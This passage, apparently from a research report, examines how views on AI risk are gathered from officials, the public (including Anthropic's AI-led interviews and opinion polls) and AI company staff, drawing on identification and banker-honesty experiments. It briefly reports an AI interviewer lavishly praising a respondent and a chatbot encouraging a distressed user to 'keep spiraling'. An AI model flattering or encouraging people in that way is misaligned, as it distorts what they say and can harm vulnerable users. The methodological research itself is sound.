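
Wei and colleagues' interviews suggest several ways companies can influence what officials believe. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, where they know far more than their opponents. The staffer also recalled a hearing at which former senior officials, then working for a cryptocurrency exchange, mixed helpful expertise with points that suited the company. In seven interviews, experts mentioned the status of industry figures. Officials may admire these figures or assume they understand AI best.

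None of Wei's interviewees suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry, as one scholar argues financial regulators did with the finance industry. This is weak evidence that AI regulators don't, because the sample included no regulators and no government in the US, UK or EU was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI.

Both explanations could account for the state reports' optimism. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. But 11 of the 18 committees had economic growth among their aims, so their members had reason to look for benefits whoever spoke to them.

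Researchers could begin to separate the two with the reports they already have. They could record each committee's official task and, where the committee published a list of outside speakers, the share who came from industry, then see which better predicts how much the committee wrote about risks. Eighteen reports would give only a rough answer. For stronger evidence, researchers could interview new officials in agencies with different mandates, before the officials first dealt with AI companies and again a year or two later. Meeting registers could show how much contact each official had with the companies. In 2023, 77 per cent of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with industry, according to a campaign group's figures that one of Wei's interviewees cited.

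## What does the public say, and what changes when an AI asks the questions?

Most people affected by AI neither build nor regulate it. Researchers have traditionally studied their views through interviews and focus groups (moderated discussions among a handful of people). Both take a lot of time, so the samples are usually small. Since about 2023, researchers have also tried AI-led interviews, which can reach thousands of people at once.

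### Hopes and fears collected by people

Human-led studies often look at one group or one use of AI. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) mentions several. Adus and colleagues ran online focus groups on how patients should take part in developing AI for healthcare. Nader and colleagues studied how media shape the public's beliefs about AI, using a survey and focus groups of people who make entertainment media. In India, Kapania and colleagues combined a survey with in-depth interviews of adult internet users, and found optimism about AI, in contrast to Western scepticism.

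In deliberative studies, people hear arguments and discuss them. Taiwan held a national deliberation on deepfakes using an online platform from Stanford University. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk before and after it, to see whether people changed their minds about how likely an AI catastrophe was and how much priority it deserved. Answers given after a discussion help to show what people think once they have considered a subject, but they are a poor guide to the views of the rest of the public, who didn't take part.

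Moreira's team compared the public with people who shape AI. They recruited 330 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched the sample to the US population on age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. The comparison group was the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential in AI, including company founders, academics, artists and political advisers.

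Each participant described AI as they would to a friend, rated their fear and hope from 0 to 10, and wrote down what they feared and hoped for. They saw the influencers' views only after this. Later they imagined a future ten years away, looked at pairs of hopes and fears that influencers had expressed, and chose from them what they wished "we" had spent money on.

In their own words, participants mentioned lost jobs most often, 144 times, compared with 74 for better healthcare and other social services, 66 for irresponsible use of AI, 65 for higher productivity and 55 for misinformation. On average, they rated their hope 0.8 points above their fear. Influencers also talked most about jobs, followed closely by loss of privacy.

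To measure how far apart the two sides were, the team used the participants' choices to rank fears and checked where the influencers' fears fell in the ranking. Suppose a group of influencers mentions one fear three times and another once. If the public ranks the first 10 per cent of the way down its list and the second 70 per cent of the way down, the group's score is (3 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.70) / 4 = 0.25. A score of 0 means complete alignment, and 0.5 is the score expected by chance. Influencers under 38 came closest to the public, followed by academics and non-billionaires.

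However, the two sides had not answered the same questions. *Time*'s journalists had interviewed the influencers about their individual achievements. The researchers then picked out hopes and fears from those interviews, sometimes inferring them from context, and reworded them. An executive talking about a product has little reason to list everything that worries them. Moreira and colleagues suggest in their abstract that influencers emphasise regulation to deflect attention from making money, but magazine interviews can't establish that motive. According to the abstract, the public fears AI getting out of control. Some participants wrote about this, but it was not among the public's five most common themes.

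### Eighty thousand conversations with Claude

In December 2025, Anthropic invited users of its chatbot Claude to talk to Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude instructed to conduct interviews. Within a week, 80,508 people from 159 countries had done so, in 70 languages. In *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, Anthropic says it believes this is the largest qualitative study ever conducted.

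Anthropic describes the tool as working in three stages. First, researchers define the study's goals, Claude drafts an interview guide, and the researchers finalise it. Claude then conducts the interviews, asking everyone the same main questions but adapting the follow-ups to their answers. Finally, Claude looks for themes and illustrative quotations, and researchers check the results.

One respondent saved the conversation and published it as *anthropic research subject #80,508*. The interviewer asked what the respondent had last used a chatbot for, then what they would have AI help with if they "could wave a magic wand". The respondent wanted help with research and planning for side projects, to be "the conductor of the symphony". After two follow-ups on what that meant, the interviewer asked about a time when AI had come close to this vision. It asked only in the second half whether AI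 might develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". It ended by asking whether the respondent had anything to add.

The follow-up questions seem to have been useful. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what being more productive would let them do, they talked about family or free time. A worker in Colombia said AI had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. Small and Cook recommend this kind of probing for second reasons.

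Claude also sorted the answers. It recorded one main hope for each person but every concern they raised, an average of 2.3.

| Concern | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Unreliability, such as invented facts | 26.7% |
| Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
| Loss of thinking skills | 16.3% |
| Weak laws and oversight | 14.7% |
| Misinformation | 13.6% |
| Surveillance and loss of privacy | 13.1% |
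| Malicious use | 13.0% |
| AI that is too restricted | 11.7% |
| AI that is too agreeable | 10.8% |
| Existential risk | 6.7% |
| No concern | about 11% |

### Why 6.7 per cent is not the share who fear catastrophe

In the table, about one Claude user in fifteen mentioned a worry about AI destroying humanity, and more mentioned AI being too restricted. These figures don't measure how common each worry is, because the interviewer never asked about extinction. It asked people to describe a hope and then to say what would go against it. Someone who has just spent several minutes describing more time with their children will naturally think of AI that makes them busier. They may also fear human extinction and not mention it, because it has nothing to do with that hope.

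The category's boundaries add to the problem. "Existential risk" included AI becoming uncontrollable or superintelligent, so some of the 6.7 per cent may not have had extinction in mind. But AI that makes decisions without oversight came under autonomy, and biological weapons under malicious use. A person who feared that terrorists would use AI to start a pandemic could therefore have been counted in the 13.0 per cent for malicious use and not in the 6.7 per cent.

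The saved transcript shows how a belief can go unexplored. The respondent brought up superintelligence and doubted that language models would lead to it. The interviewer acknowledged "broader concerns" but went back to an earlier remark about tools that require too little of their users. Someone studying AI risk would have asked what the respondent expected to happen if superintelligence did arrive.

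When asked at the end for anything else, the respondent described how a chatbot had encouraged them to "keep spiraling" during a period of stress and illness. This was arguably the most serious harm in the conversation, but the respondent had not mentioned it when asked about concerns. The percentages in the table are based on answers to that question, so a story like this might not have been counted. When Anthropic used classifiers to find complaints about unreliability anywhere in the interview, with a slightly different definition, the share rose from 26.7 to 37 per cent.

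Polls that name the danger produce much higher figures. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The poll followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised the figure. It also covered a different population from Anthropic's study and took place nine months later.

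Two surveys of US adults from June 2025 allow a fairer comparison. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) surveyed 5,023 people, of whom 57 per cent rated the risks of AI to society as high. Pew's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* explains that people were asked to give the main reason for their ratings in their own words. According to a summary by the website New Space Economy, 17 per cent of those who rated the risks as high named a loss of human control, which is about 10 per cent of all adults (0.57 × 0.17). In YouGov's survey, 43 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race.

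Losing control of AI was a much rarer worry in Pew's survey than the end of humanity was in YouGov's, even though it sounds broader and milder. This is most likely because Pew's respondents had to think of losing control themselves and choose it over every other reason, while YouGov's only had to say how much the end of humanity concerned them.

Prompting has a similar effect on ordinary worries. In November and December 2025, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans online through YouGov for *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record*. Respondents read a list of 20 possible harms and rated how worried they were about each. The table compares their answers with the concerns that Claude users raised in the interviews.

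| Concern | Claude users who raised it in an interview | Americans at least somewhat worried when shown a list |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 22.3% (includes other economic worries) | 64% |
| Loss of thinking skills, or dependence on AI for thinking | 16.3% | 56% |
| Misinformation | 13.6% | 52% |
| Existential risk, or AI "going rogue" | 6.7% | Between 25% and 50% |

Anthropic's summary gives no exact figure for AI going rogue. The range follows from its statements that at least a quarter of Americans worried about each harm listed, and that most people were "not worried" for all but three.

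Part of the gap comes from who answered, since heavy users of AI tend to worry less. But even among Americans who used AI at work every day, 54 per cent worried about job loss, while only 24.6 per cent of North American Claude users raised jobs or the economy in the interviews. The list probably explains most of that difference.

An unprompted mention shows what is on someone's mind in a particular conversation, and a prompted answer shows whether they accept a worry once somebody names it, but neither is a good measure of how strongly they hold it. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. These voters may see no way for politicians to prevent extinction, or they may have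 agreed with a frightening statement without much thought. An interviewer could find out by asking what they expect to happen, and when.

Prompted answers can also be hard to reconcile with one another. In a separate survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, and 41 per cent were concerned, two points lower than the figure for AI alone. It should be at least as high, because anyone who fears that AI will end the human race should also fear that a technology will. The surveys had different samples and the gap could be chance, but there is no sign that the broader question, which also covers nuclear and biological weapons, made more people worried.

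### When the company's product is the interviewer

The people in Anthropic's interviews were its customers. Anthropic used its own product to interview them and sort their answers, and its staff wrote up the results. The company had an interest in the findings, and so did the respondents, because the interviewer told them their answers would help shape how Anthropic thinks about AI in everyday life. Under the company's privacy policy, their answers counted as "Feedback". Customers would naturally use such a conversation to complain about wrong answers and excessive refusals, which the company could fix. This may help explain why unreliability ranked first among their concerns. Americans who filled in the list-based survey worried most about jobs.

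Some respondents spoke to the interviewer as if it were the chatbot they used every day. A South Korean user who had lost a friend said, "I talked more with you [Claude] then", and then, "I should have talked with that friend, not you." This person was willing to criticise Claude directly. Others may have been gentler with a chatbot they relied on for company or comfort, but the published quotations can't show how many.

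The AI interviewer also praised the respondent freely. In the saved transcript, it called one answer "a powerful image" and another "beautifully articulated", and it repeated the respondent's conductor metaphor several times. Potter and Hepburn found that a human interviewer's murmurs of agreement could help produce an answer. A model that warmly endorses each point may encourage people to elaborate on what they have already said and give them less reason to change the subject.

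When Claude both conducts the interviews and sorts the answers, it can make the same error twice. If it tends to overlook passing remarks about losing control, it may fail to ask about them and then fail to label them. Researchers could test the labels by having people independently code a sample of the transcripts and by giving the same sample to another company's model. Using a different model to sort the transcripts would not recover the answers to follow-up questions that Claude never asked.

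Anthropic acknowledges several of these limits. Its respondents were active users who had already found AI valuable. The interview asked about people's hopes first, then about concerns that would conflict with those hopes, which may have led them to dwell on the positive and on conflicts between hopes and concerns. People may also have put less effort into the later questions.

Anthropic replies that the order of the questions can't fully explain one of its main findings, that hopes and fears about the same thing often occur in the same person. Those who valued AI for emotional support, for example, were three times as likely to fear becoming dependent on it. Anthropic argues that if the interview's structure had caused this, the effect should have been about equally strong for all five pairs of hopes and fears it examined. Instead, people with a given hope were between 1.6 and 3.0 times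 as likely to have the matching fear, and the link was weakest for economic hopes and fears.

This is a reasonable argument that question order didn't produce the whole pattern, but order could easily affect some subjects more than others. A person who has just described how AI comforts them at night is likely to think of dependence when asked what would go against that vision. Someone who hopes to start a business with AI may think of bad software or high prices before other people's jobs. Anthropic's reply also covers only which hopes and fears go together, not how many people would have mentioned existential risk if the interviewer had asked about dangers first. Anthropic could find out by randomly assigning half the respondents to each order.

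In Anthropic's survey of the general public, only 15 per cent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Independent experts had 43 per cent and the federal government 20 per cent. Quinnipiac's poll, which Anthropic did not commission, also found low trust, with 74 per cent having little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

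Anthropic published the 15 per cent figure, which is some evidence that it doesn't release only flattering results. But distrust was easier to detect in the survey than in the interviews, because the survey included people who never use AI and asked about trust directly. The roughly 6 per cent of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted every institution more, including AI companies. A study of only Claude users would therefore probably have underestimated the public's distrust even if the interviewer had asked about it.

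Heavy use doesn't always go with less worry. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), respondents whose work AI had sped up most were more concerned about losing jobs to it. This analysis compared users with one another, while the survey discussed earlier compared users with non-users. People who start out relaxed about AI may worry more as it gets better at their work.

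### What people say they do with AI

*Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test of the interviewer on 1,250 professionals before the large study. They were 1,000 people from a range of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work, all recruited through websites that pay for small online tasks. The interviews took 10 to 15 minutes. Anthropic published the transcripts with the participants' consent, so outsiders can check how the interviewer asked its questions and whether they would have labelled the answers differently.

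Such a check would be worthwhile because Anthropic had included its hypotheses about each group in the interviewer's instructions. A human interviewer who knows what the researchers expect to find may unintentionally steer people towards it, and a language model with the same information could do so in all 1,250 conversations.

Anthropic also compared what people said about their use of AI with an earlier analysis of Claude conversations. In the interviews, 65 per cent described AI's main role as "augmentation", meaning working on a task together with it, and 35 per cent as "automation", meaning handing the task over. In the conversations, 47 per cent of tasks involved augmentation and 49 per cent automation.

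People may well exaggerate their own contribution, since 69 per cent of the general sample mentioned that using AI at work can carry a stigma. But the gap between the interviews and the records doesn't prove that they do, because the two came from different people, and some of the professionals may have mainly used other companies' models. Anthropic adds that a conversation can look more automated than it was, because users may rework the output after the chat ends.

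The first figure is also a share of people, while the second is a share of tasks. In a group of 100 people with ten tasks each, 65 might mainly collaborate with AI, doing six tasks together with it and handing over four, while the other 35 do two together with it and hand over eight. If all 100 described their main use truthfully, 65 per cent would say augmentation, but only (65 × 6 + 35 × 2) / 1,000, or 46 per cent, of the tasks would involve it. The real gap could therefore exist without anyone misdescribing their work. To measure misreporting, Anthropic would need permission to compare each person's answers with that person's records.

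The interviews themselves provided some of the best evidence of a gap between ideals and practice. All 125 creative professionals wanted to stay in control of their work, yet many described moments when AI had made the creative decisions. One artist estimated the split as "60% AI, 40% my ideas". A fact-checker whose colleague had said they hated AI admitted, "I don't tell anyone my process". These people told an AI interviewer things they might have hidden from colleagues, but they might have told a sympathetic human interviewer too.

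Almost 98 per cent of participants rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7, and 99 per cent would recommend the format. These ratings show that participants found the interviews pleasant and felt understood, but they could have enjoyed the conversation and still left out what mattered most.

### Do people tell a machine more?

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned university students to a text chat with an AI or a human interviewer and told them which it was. The interviews were about asking for academic help, including a time when the student had needed help but not asked for it. Both kinds of interviewer used the same chat window and guide. The table shows averages for the 41 interviews analysed, except for the median length and the number of people who skipped questions.

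| | Human interviewer (21 interviews) | AI interviewer (20 interviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 28.3 minutes | 28.9 minutes |
| Questions per interview | 14 | 31 |
| Characters per answer | 150 | 112 |
| Characters per interview | 1,968 | 3,244 |
| How specific the answers were, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| People who skipped a question | 0 | 5 |

The AI collected 65 per cent more text, mainly because it was faster. It took about 3 seconds to produce a question, while the human interviewers took about 39 seconds to read an answer and type the next question. Individual answers were shorter with the AI, although this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. More text therefore doesn't mean that anyone went deeper into a subject. The study was also too small to rule out that human interviewers got substantially more specific answers, by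 as much as 0.7 points on the five-point scale.

Both the human and AI interviewers were at a disadvantage. The humans had some training but were not experts, and they had to work by text, without tone of voice or facial expressions. The AI ran on a small model with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and it malfunctioned on the first day, so the researchers discarded four interviews. The model behind Anthropic's interviewer was far more capable and could probably ask better follow-ups. But text chats with students can't show whether it would get fuller answers than a skilled person interviewing face to face.

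In an earlier study, *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024), students took part in both a human-led and an AI-led interview, in random order. Comparing each student's two interviews removes the effect of some people being more talkative than others. But the study was a class activity in which other students monitored the AI interviews for technical problems, which may have discouraged participants from confiding in the AI.

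Candour is harder to measure than length, because researchers rarely know what a person is holding back. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), participants found it easier to disclose things when no human was judging them, but they also felt less obliged to elaborate. The review *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) suggests AI interviewers for sensitive subjects such as money and sexuality, where social desirability bias could distort what people tell a human. It also recommends them for studies in which follow-up questions are not pivotal. This is a problem for research on AI risk, where researchers often need follow-up questions to tell a considered fear from a slogan.

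These advantages may also shrink when the sensitive subject is AI itself. Someone ashamed of relying on a chatbot might admit it more easily to a chatbot, but someone who thinks Anthropic is endangering the world has less reason to confide in Anthropic's product and may not have an account.

In the study by Guven and colleagues, five people in the AI group used the skip button, 22 times between them, and nobody in the human group did. If the type of interviewer made no difference, the chance of all five being in the AI group would be about 2 per cent. Guven and colleagues suggest that people may find it less rude to refuse a machine, treat the conversation more like a survey, or have tired of repetitive questions. Seven of the 20 AI interviews reached the guide's maximum of 44 questions.

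Skipping a question is a much smaller step than abandoning the interview. The students had come to a room on campus for a fixed appointment and a free lunch, with the interviewers next door, so walking out would have been awkward. Someone talking to an AI at home can close the chat window. If the people who leave early have the least patience for AI, the finished interviews will make the public seem more comfortable with AI than it is.

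## Does identifying with an institution change what people say about it?

AI company employees depend on their employer for pay, and many also see working there as part of who they are. Mael and Ashforth write in *Alumni and their alma mater* (1992) that people who identify with an organisation experience its successes and failures as their own. Such people therefore tend to take criticism of the organisation personally.

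Identifying with an employer differs from liking it. In their research review *Identification in Organizations*, Ashforth, Harrison and Corley (2008) explain that committed employees view the organisation positively but still see it as separate from themselves. Employees who identify with it share its fate. Staff at the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey felt angry, frustrated and disappointed when the media attacked its reputation for being humane.

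Identification can also change what people believe, because members often adopt the organisation's values, goals and beliefs as their own. But it affects them only when they are thinking about their membership, and a researcher can accidentally prompt them to do so. Ashforth and colleagues describe a study in which some schoolteachers expected researchers to compare their survey answers with those of kindergarten staff, and these teachers identified more strongly with their occupation. Teachers who expected a comparison with other types of school identified more strongly with their own organisation. Similarly, an AI engineer might answer as a member of the company when asked about a competitor, and as an engineer when asked about politicians.

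Mael and Ashforth measured identification with six statements, which respondents typically rate from 1 to 5. Two of the statements are that criticism of the organisation feels like a personal insult and that the respondent usually says "we" when talking about it. The score is the average rating. According to *Psychometric Evaluation of the Identification with the Country Scale*, this is still one of the most widely used measures of identification with a group. A high score shows only that a person has a stake in the organisation beyond their salary, not that their account of it is wrong.

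### Belief, defence and concealment

Suppose an engineer who identifies strongly with a frontier AI company says its tests would catch a dangerous model. The engineer may sincerely believe this after years among confident colleagues, or may have doubts but take the question as an attack and defend the company. The engineer may also know about a failed test and have decided not to mention it.

| | What the engineer thinks | What might help the interviewer |
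|---|---|---|
| **Sincere belief shaped by membership** | The tests would work | Comparing the answer with test records or outsiders' views |
| **Defensive talk** | The tests might not work, but this is no time to say so | A less accusing question, or a request for a specific episode |
| **Deliberate concealment** | The tests have already failed | Protection for the engineer, and access to documents |

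Anonymity helps most when interviewees are hiding something. A friendlier question may calm a defensive engineer but is unlikely to get them to reveal a secret, especially if they also have legal or financial reasons to keep it.

### An accusation at a family reunion

*The Role of Identification in Giving Sense to Unethical Organizational Behavior* (Ploeger and Bisel, 2013) reports an experiment on whether people who identify with their employer defend it more. The participants were 318 full-time workers, almost all in the United States, and nearly two thirds worked for organisations with more than 500 members. Ploeger and Bisel recruited them by snowball sampling, starting with their own contacts.

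Participants imagined being at a family reunion, where a cousin asked what they thought of accusations against their employer. The cousin had read online that the employer might be involved in a class action lawsuit over gender discrimination. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two versions of the story. In the ambiguous version, the participant had heard only office gossip, and nobody was certain that any discrimination was happening. In the certain version, the participant had read official reports and heard from women they trusted, and the employer had just settled the lawsuit. Participants then typed a reply to the cousin as if their real employer were involved.

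Ploeger and Bisel measured defensiveness in two ways. Participants rated how intense, forceful, emotional and passionate they had felt. Coders also counted each time a participant's reply praised the organisation, shut down the discussion, denied the accusation, cast doubt on it or played it down. "Now, go have another beer" counted as shutting down the discussion. Any reply that readily admitted guilt scored zero. Agreement between coders was reasonably good, at 0.73 by the end of the coding on a scale where 1 is perfect.

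| | How strongly people felt | Defences in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger identification** | Stronger feelings (explains 5% of the variation) | More defences (explains 2%) |
| **Ambiguous guilt** | No significant difference | 1.72 on average, against 1.04 when guilt was certain |
| **Longer service** | No significant link | More defences (explains 3%) |

Identification was weakly linked to defensive language. Among people given the same version of the story, those who scored one point higher on the five-point identification scale used about 0.3 more defences. Making the employer's guilt ambiguous instead of certain added about 0.67 defences, more than twice as many.

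The evidence on ambiguity is also stronger because the researchers assigned ambiguity at random. They could not randomly assign identification, and they measured it only after participants had replied to the cousin, so defending their employer may have made participants feel closer to it. People who work for a fair employer may also identify with it more and have better reasons to doubt an accusation. In that case, some of what the coders counted as defensiveness was accurate testimony.

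A similar problem affects the result on ambiguity. Saying that there are two sides to every story counted as a defence, but it is a sensible response to office gossip. Ploeger and Bisel tried to allow for this by not counting statements that only repeated the facts of the story, such as a remark that it was hearsay. Even so, part of the difference between 1.72 and 1.04 probably reflects reasonable caution. But people still used about one defence on average when they knew their employer had discriminated against women, and caution about the facts can't explain that.

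Most questions about AI risk resemble the ambiguous version. Nobody can yet show whether a future model will escape human control, and experts can interpret the same test results differently. A loyal employee can therefore defend the company with many true statements, such as that the evidence is incomplete or that critics have misunderstood a test. An interviewer can't treat "we don't know yet" as a sign of loyalty, because it is often the correct answer.

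A researcher could separate loyalty from caution by describing the same safety incident to everyone and randomly naming either the respondent's own company or a competitor. If staff found the evidence inconclusive only when it concerned their own company, loyalty would be the likely reason. Interviewers can also ask about established facts, such as whether a particular test was complete before launch. The experiment suggests that people will defend the company less on such questions, though they may feel just as strongly about them.

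### Bankers and coin tosses

Ploeger and Bisel studied what people said about an employer. A better-known experiment, *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014), tested whether merely thinking about work makes people less honest. The researchers randomly divided 128 employees of a large international bank into two groups. One group answered seven questions about their work, including which bank employed them and what their job was. The other answered questions unrelated to work, such as how much television they watched.

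Everyone then tossed a coin ten times, unobserved, and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20, but participants received the money only if their total was at least as high as that of a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial. Nobody could tell whether an individual had lied, but an honest group should report wins on about half of its tosses.

The bankers who had answered questions about television reported winning 51.6 per cent of their tosses, close to chance. Those who had answered questions about work reported winning 58.2 per cent, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.033). If half of this second group's tosses really won, the extra 8.2 percentage points were losses reported as wins, or about 16 per cent of the group's losing tosses (8.2 / 50).

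Cohn and colleagues found no significant effect among 133 employees from other industries. They also asked 222 students about banking, to test whether the subject of money was enough to make people cheat, and again found no significant effect. They concluded that the bank's culture had weakened its employees' honesty. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, argues that the bankers may instead have been doing what their profession requires, and that the experiment can't separate the two explanations. This objection matters less to an interviewer, because it is a problem if questions about someone's job change their later answers for either reason.

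Many interviews open with questions about the respondent's job. The IBM study began by asking developers about their agent and their role in the team. Such questions would be hard to avoid, and the coin-toss result may not apply to interviews, because cheating at coin tosses for money is very different from describing a safety problem. But a researcher could easily test the effect by asking half the respondents about their job at the beginning and the other half at the end.

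### The banks that refused

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with 620 bankers in the Asia Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. Both samples showed signs of cheating, but questions about work did not significantly increase it. In the Asia Pacific sample, the gap between the groups was about 0.1 winning tosses out of ten, compared with 0.66 in the original study. That sample was nearly five times as large as the original, so it would probably have detected an effect of the original size.

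The new study differed from the original in several ways, including smaller rewards of about $14 a toss. It is also unclear whether the questions made bankers in the Middle East think about work. The researchers checked this with word puzzles, expecting that a banker with work in mind should complete "_ _oker" as "broker". Many wrote "cooker", a local word for a stove, and the group that had answered questions about work gave hardly any more banking words than the other group. The puzzles may have been a poor test, since they came from a study of a different kind of bank in a different country.

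The most important difference may be which banks took part. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019), the team approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed. Many of the institutions worried about what the study would find. A lawyer who helped with recruitment said that banks feared exposing weaknesses in their culture, as Sloat reports in *Do dishonest people become bankers, or does banking make them dishonest?*

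The original team replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less likely to take part. Ritter (2019) reports in *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* that the bank in the original study had been involved in several prominent legal disputes. Rahwan and colleagues largely agree, and expect that only banks with a sound culture agreed to participate in their study. The second study therefore shows that the effect is not universal among bankers, but can't show that the first result was a fluke. Cohn and colleagues pointed out in their own summary of the first result that it doesn't apply to banking as a whole.

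Any study that needs an employer's permission has this problem. Suppose staff habitually play down safety problems at five of ten AI companies. If four of the five companies without the habit allow a study, and only one of the five with it does, a researcher will find the habit at one in five of the companies studied, although it exists at half of the ten. Interviewing more people at the companies that agreed would not correct this error. The 2019 study had 768 bankers from only two banks.

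The problem is worse for frontier AI because there are so few companies that a single refusal can remove a large part of the industry from the sample. Researchers can invite employees directly, as Field did, but may then miss people who won't speak without their employer's approval. They should at least report how many companies they approached and how many refused, as Rahwan's team did. A refusal isn't by itself evidence of a bad safety culture, since a company may simply fear bad publicity.

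### Which way does loyalty push at AI companies?

Cohn's team based their experiment on the theory that thinking about a group moves people towards its norms. On this theory, loyal staff at a company that treats talk of danger as alarmism would play down the danger. But some AI companies encourage such talk, and loyalty there could lead staff to give higher estimates of the risk.

Anthropic, the clearest example, built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity, according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post account of how Dario Amodei leads the staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks, jokingly known as "Dario Vision Quests". A new employee who admires Amodei could easily adopt his view of the danger along with his vocabulary.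 Leading AI researchers also routinely state the odds of extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), so an estimate that alarms the public may be conventional among the speaker's colleagues.

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, agreed with the warning and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Fortune (2026) reported that he put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, also wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction. Both men's statements were consistent with the company's usual message.

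Loyalty could explain their beliefs, but so could selection and inside knowledge, which came up in the comparison with academics. Coxon evidently kept the same estimate of the danger after deciding to leave, which counts somewhat against loyalty as its main cause.

It is more straightforward to argue that loyalty reduces criticism of the employer's own conduct, and Ploeger and Bisel's experiment gives this some support. But Hubinger's posts show that loyalty doesn't always silence people. He wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, he also wrote that "Anthropic is trying its best" and that the risk from current models was low. Loyalty would produce this mix of harshness about the company's progress and generosity about its effort,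 but so would an honest opinion of a company that is trying hard to solve a very difficult problem.

Employees can have other loyalties too. Nolan describes a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. Someone who identifies with both may defend the company to a journalist and criticise it to friends in the movement. The two answers could both be sincere, because each conversation reminds the person of a different group they belong to.

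Some employees may be more interested in defending themselves than in defending their company. *Interpreting organizational survey results* (Hausdorf, Risavy and Stanley, 2011) analysed an anonymous survey of 1,290 staff at four Canadian healthcare organisations. On a five-point scale, staff gave an average of 4.14 to statements about their own sense of responsibility, but only 2.85 to statements about how well the organisation communicated. Across all 35 statements, the more a statement was about the employee, the more favourably staff tended to answer it (a correlation of 0.52).

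It is unlikely that almost everyone works better than the organisation they make up, although these staff may really have been better at taking responsibility than their organisations were at communicating. The pattern evidently persisted despite anonymity. A safety researcher at an AI company might similarly blame managers for rushing a release while overrating the tests their own team built.

These influences affect some questions more than others.

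| Question to an employee | Likely effect of loyalty |
|---|---|
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe? | Moves the answer towards the leaders' view, which may be higher or lower |
| Is your company more careful than its competitors? | Favours "yes" |
| Would your team's tests catch a dangerous model? | Favours "yes", which also protects the employee's self-image |
| Did the company finish its planned tests before the last release? | Leaves little room for interpretation, but gives a reason to conceal a "no" |

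Identifying with an employer probably affects answers to the question about competitors most. Ashforth and colleagues explain that people judge the groups they belong to partly by comparing them with others. Employees who are asked to compare companies therefore have a chance to feel good about their own. The question is also hard to answer well because employees know how their own company makes decisions but mostly see the mistakes its competitors make in public. Employees of two close competitors can each sincerely say that their own company is the careful one, although they can't both be right.

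The question about catastrophe is harder to judge because the size and direction of the effect depend on the company. Researchers could give staff at several companies the Mael and Ashforth scale and ask them to estimate the risk. If identification affects their answers, staff who identify strongly with their company should give estimates closer to its leaders' public positions than colleagues who don't. Repeating the questions a year or two later would help show whether the identification or the agreement came first.

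### When a company interviews its own staff

In August 2025, for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, and interviewed 53 of them in depth, about how they used Claude in their daily work. On average, staff said they used it in 59 per cent of their work and were 50 per cent more productive as a result. They estimated that a year earlier they had used it in 28 per cent of their work, with a productivity gain of 20 per cent.

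Anthropic's researchers recruited about half of the respondents through posts on internal message channels. They also wrote directly to 207 people in 20 teams, and 31 per cent replied. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond.

Anthropic lists several weaknesses of this approach. People who were especially engaged with Claude, or had strong opinions about it, may have been more likely to answer. The respondents were all Anthropic employees and were not anonymous, so they may have exaggerated Claude's benefits. They may also have misremembered the previous year. Productivity is hard to judge, and METR found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI had helped them. Anthropic recommends that future research collect data anonymously.

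Anthropic had access to records that outside researchers rarely have, and it compared the answers with 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that Claude took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2. The number of code changes each engineer completed per day had also risen by 67 per cent when the company adopted the tool. These figures make it credible that staff were relying on Claude more and producing more code, but they can't confirm the 50 per cent gain, because more code isn't necessarily more useful work.

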